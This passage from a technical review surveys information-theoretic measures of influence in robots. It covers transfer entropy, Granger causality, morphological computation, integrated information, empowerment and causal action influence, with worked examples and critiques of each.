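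The absolute values need some caution. The analysis sorted each variable into eight states. With 1,000 steps of data, Kirkley's formula gives a bias of about 0.28 bits if all combinations of states are equally likely and an analyst estimates their probabilities by counting. Lungarella and Sporns used a smoother estimator. They also compared the peaks with the values at delays of seven steps, where little real influence should remain, and this comparison is better evidence than the size of the peaks.

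Their four-legged robot walked among red and blue blocks and learned which colour was rewarding. Red was rewarding for the first 3,000 of 8,000 steps, and transfer entropy from the red image to the head peaked at 0.449 bits. After the researchers switched the reward to blue, transfer entropy to the head fell for the red image and rose for the blue image, peaking at 0.412 bits. In this case the controller itself had changed, because learning altered the weight each colour had in directing the head. These figures come from a single representative run.

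The body's design also affected transfer entropy in the third robot, a simulated one on wheels. Lungarella and Sporns varied how densely the light sensors clustered at the centre of its eye and ran the robot five times with each design, for 4,096 steps per run. Transfer entropy between the centre of the eye and the wheels was higher in both directions when the sensors were more concentrated at the centre, although the robot behaved much the same.

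Lungarella and Sporns called the measure a useful heuristic, but said that a truly causal description would need interventions.

Other researchers applied Granger causality inside the controllers of brain-based devices, which are robots run by detailed simulations of brain areas. In 2007, Anil Seth and Gerald Edelman analysed Darwin X, a robot that learned to find a hidden platform using a simulated hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. They traced the neural activity that led to a particular output back through the known connections, then used Granger causality to select the interactions that helped to predict that output. Only a small share did, and that share shrank as the robot learned. The known wiring ruled out links between unconnected units, but a Granger test can't show that silencing the selected connections would change the robot's behaviour.

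Schmidt, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013) studied a quadruped running on different grounds in *Bootstrapping Perception using Information Theory*. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018) describes transfer entropy experiments of this kind on a four-legged robot called Puppy. The researchers first sent it random motor commands to find the relationships that came from its body alone. Transfer entropy was strongest from each motor to the angle of the hip joint it drove, as expected.

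The pattern changed when Puppy used a coordinated gait. In a bounding gait that turned right, for example, motor commands predicted sensor readings from the hind knees and left foot. Transfer entropy fell overall on high-friction ground, which resisted the robot's movements and made them less smooth.

The results with random commands are the most likely to reflect causal influence. In a gait, by contrast, the commands to all four legs follow a shared rhythm, so a command to one leg can predict another leg's sensor readings without moving that leg. The gait results are still useful for recognising the ground under the robot's feet, which requires only prediction.

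Soft robots provide another reason to work from recordings. *Measuring information transfer in a soft robotic arm* (2014) uses an information-theoretic approach because it can handle nonlinear movement and doesn't require the arm's exact equations.

### How much the body contributes

A robot's body can do work that its controller would otherwise have to do. Zahedi and Ay's example is the Passive Dynamic Walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope with no controller at all. This contribution from the body and surroundings is called morphological computation. Zahedi and Ay proposed two ways to measure it, both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

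MC_A = 1 − I(W′;A|W) / log |W|

MC_W = I(W′;W|A) / log |W|

Here |W| is the number of possible world states. MC_A starts at its maximum, which attributes everything to the body, and subtracts the effect of the action, while MC_W starts at zero and adds the effect of the present world state on the next one. A robot can't record W, so Zahedi and Ay also defined versions that use sensor readings instead. In the sensor version of MC_A, the subtracted term is the transfer entropy from the motors to the sensors with one step of history. They also defined a version of MC_A that uses information flows, which the robot can calculate with the action-effect formula.

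They first tested the measures on a model in which every variable has two values. The model lets an experimenter adjust how closely the next world state follows the present one and how closely it follows the action. Its extreme settings give these values:

| Actions | What the next world state follows | MC_A | MC_W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The present world | 1 | 1 |
| Random | The action | 0 | 0 |
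| Random | Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Random | Both equally | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Copied from the world | Any of these | 1 | 0 |

When the next world state is pure noise, MC_A attributes all the influence to the body because the action explains nothing. The bottom row shows a more serious problem. If the action always copies the world, neither improves a prediction made from the other, so both conditional informations are zero whatever the mechanism. A recording can't separate the two influences, just as it couldn't separate the full copier from the partial one. Making the robot act at random would reveal which of the other four rows applies.

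Zahedi and Ay illustrate the disagreement between MC_A and MC_W with one of Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, whose two light sensors are wired directly to its two motors. For this vehicle, MC_A is 1 and MC_W is 0. They suggest using MC_A if one regards the wires as part of the body, and MC_W if one regards them as the controller. They also suggest treating a large gap between the measures as a sign that the robot may be reacting deterministically to its sensors.

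In the second experiment, a controller had to keep a simulated pendulum rotating at one turn per second. It could apply a force 100 times a second, but did so only if the measured speed was off by more than a threshold. With a high threshold and no sensor noise, the controller stopped acting after about two seconds, and inertia kept the pendulum rotating. The sensor versions of MC_A were close to 1, and those of MC_W reached their highest value, about 0.54. With a threshold of zero, the controller corrected the speed at every step. MC_W fell almost to zero, as it should, but MC_A stayed close to 1 because the force was a fixed function of the speed. Each run had only 5,000 updates for 27,000 possible combinations of values, so small differences between the scores mean little.

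*Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) returned to the two-valued model and split the information about the next world state into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. It proposed the world's unique information as the measure of the body's contribution. The split explains why the earlier measures disagree. When the action copies the world, all the information that the two provide about the next world state is redundant. MC_W excludes this information, while MC_A counts it as the body's contribution. However, the result of the split depends on the chosen definition of redundancy.

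A more direct test is to change the body and keep the controller. Ay and Zahedi simulated a chain of five two-wheeled robots connected by joints. Each wheel had its own controller, which sensed only that wheel's speed. The controllers learned to make their readings varied but predictable, and the chain began to travel long distances in one direction. When the researchers removed the joints and left all ten controllers unchanged, the robots turned on the spot more often and their paths became shorter and less smooth, a difference that must come from the joints.

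The joints help by coordinating the wheels. Each controller tried to reverse direction on about 15% of updates, and the chain reversed only if at least six of the ten did so at once. If the controllers acted independently, that would happen on about 0.14% of updates.

*Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory* (2026) extends this line of work to modern walking robots. It tests its measures on a simple linear model, a simulated leg and a full simulated quadruped with a learned controller, using the MIT Cheetah and Unitree Go family of robots as a benchmark. Engineers had previously compared the transmissions in such legs by calculating how quickly each could respond, and the information measures led to the same conclusions without that specialised analysis. This agreement with an independent method is a stronger check than the earlier measures had, but it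 doesn't show that the measures would work as well on data from a physical robot.

### The body's contribution and integrated information

A robot's controller may need less internal communication if the body contributes more to the robot's behavior. Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, tested this on simulated two-wheeled robots that had to avoid the walls of a racetrack. Each robot had two sensors that registered only whether they touched a wall, two binary controller units, and wheels that turned fast or slowly. Langer and Ay varied the sensors' length from 0.5 to 2.75 units.

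For each length, they recorded 20 million sensor and motor values while the robots moved at random, which met the requirement that every command occur in every situation. Starting from 100 random distributions, they then calculated the controllers that gave the robots the best chance of surviving two more moves. They measured the body's contribution by I(S′;S|A). They measured integrated information by how much each controller unit's next state depended on the other unit, given its own state and the sensor readings.

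As the sensors became longer, the body's contribution rose and integrated information fell. Langer and Ay conclude that a robot that can rely more on its body needs less integration in its controller.

Their control experiment makes this explanation doubtful. They repeated the calculation for robots whose controller units had no connection to the wheels and found the same pattern. Those units could not help the robots survive, so integration can't have fallen because the robots needed them less. In the fully connected robots, too, integrated information was highest with the shortest sensors, where the controller had almost no effect on the wheels. Langer and Ay therefore warn that integrated information can't show what a controller contributes unless one also measures the information flowing into and out of it. The controller improved survival mainly at sensor lengths of 1.25 to 2.5, and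 both flows were high in roughly the same range.

The score for the body's contribution can be high even when the body isn't helping. Very long sensors touch a wall most of the time whatever the robot does, so each reading predicts the next very well. The score kept rising with sensor length, but the robots survived best at lengths between 1.25 and 2.25.

### Measures built on the robot's own actions

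Instead of asking what influenced a robot's behaviour, a measure can ask what the robot is able to influence. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment for this purpose in 2005. Zahedi and Ay define it for a world state w as

empowerment(w) = max I(W′;A|w), over all ways of distributing the actions

Empowerment is the channel capacity from the robot's actions to the next state of the world. It measures how much the actions could influence the world, so a robot that stands still can have high empowerment. Zahedi and Ay point out that empowerment conflicts with MC_A, which is highest when actions make little difference, and speculate that a robot could balance the two to find the right amount of control.

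Maximilian Seitzer, Bernhard Schölkopf and Georg Martius introduced causal action influence in 2021. It measures the influence of a robot's action on one particular object j in one particular situation s:

CAI(s) = I(S′_j;A|S = s)

The actions come from a distribution that gives every action some probability, such as a uniform one. Suppose a robot arm has four commands, and a ball lies next to its gripper. One command pushes the ball left, one pushes it right, and two leave it where it is. If the robot normally chooses the idle commands 98% of the time, the measures give:

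| Distribution of commands | Influence on the ball (bits) |
|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | 0.16 |
| Uniform, as in causal action influence | 1.50 |
| The most informative one, as in empowerment | 1.58 |

If the ball is out of reach, all three values are zero. Transfer entropy from the commands to the ball would average over both situations, so with the ball in reach on 5% of steps, normal behaviour would give about 0.008 bits, which is easy to miss in a short recording.

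Seitzer and colleagues used the measure to speed up learning in simulated robot arms. They trained a neural network to predict an object's next position from the current situation and the action, then compared its predictions for different actions. An arm needed less data to learn manipulation tasks when it was rewarded for reaching situations where it could influence the object.

Both measures rely on a robot's ability to choose its own commands, so they avoid the common driver that complicates recordings of normal behaviour. Causal action influence still needs a record of everything that affects both the command and the object, and enough variety in past commands to train the prediction model. Neither measure quantifies influence from the sensors to the motors or between units inside the controller.
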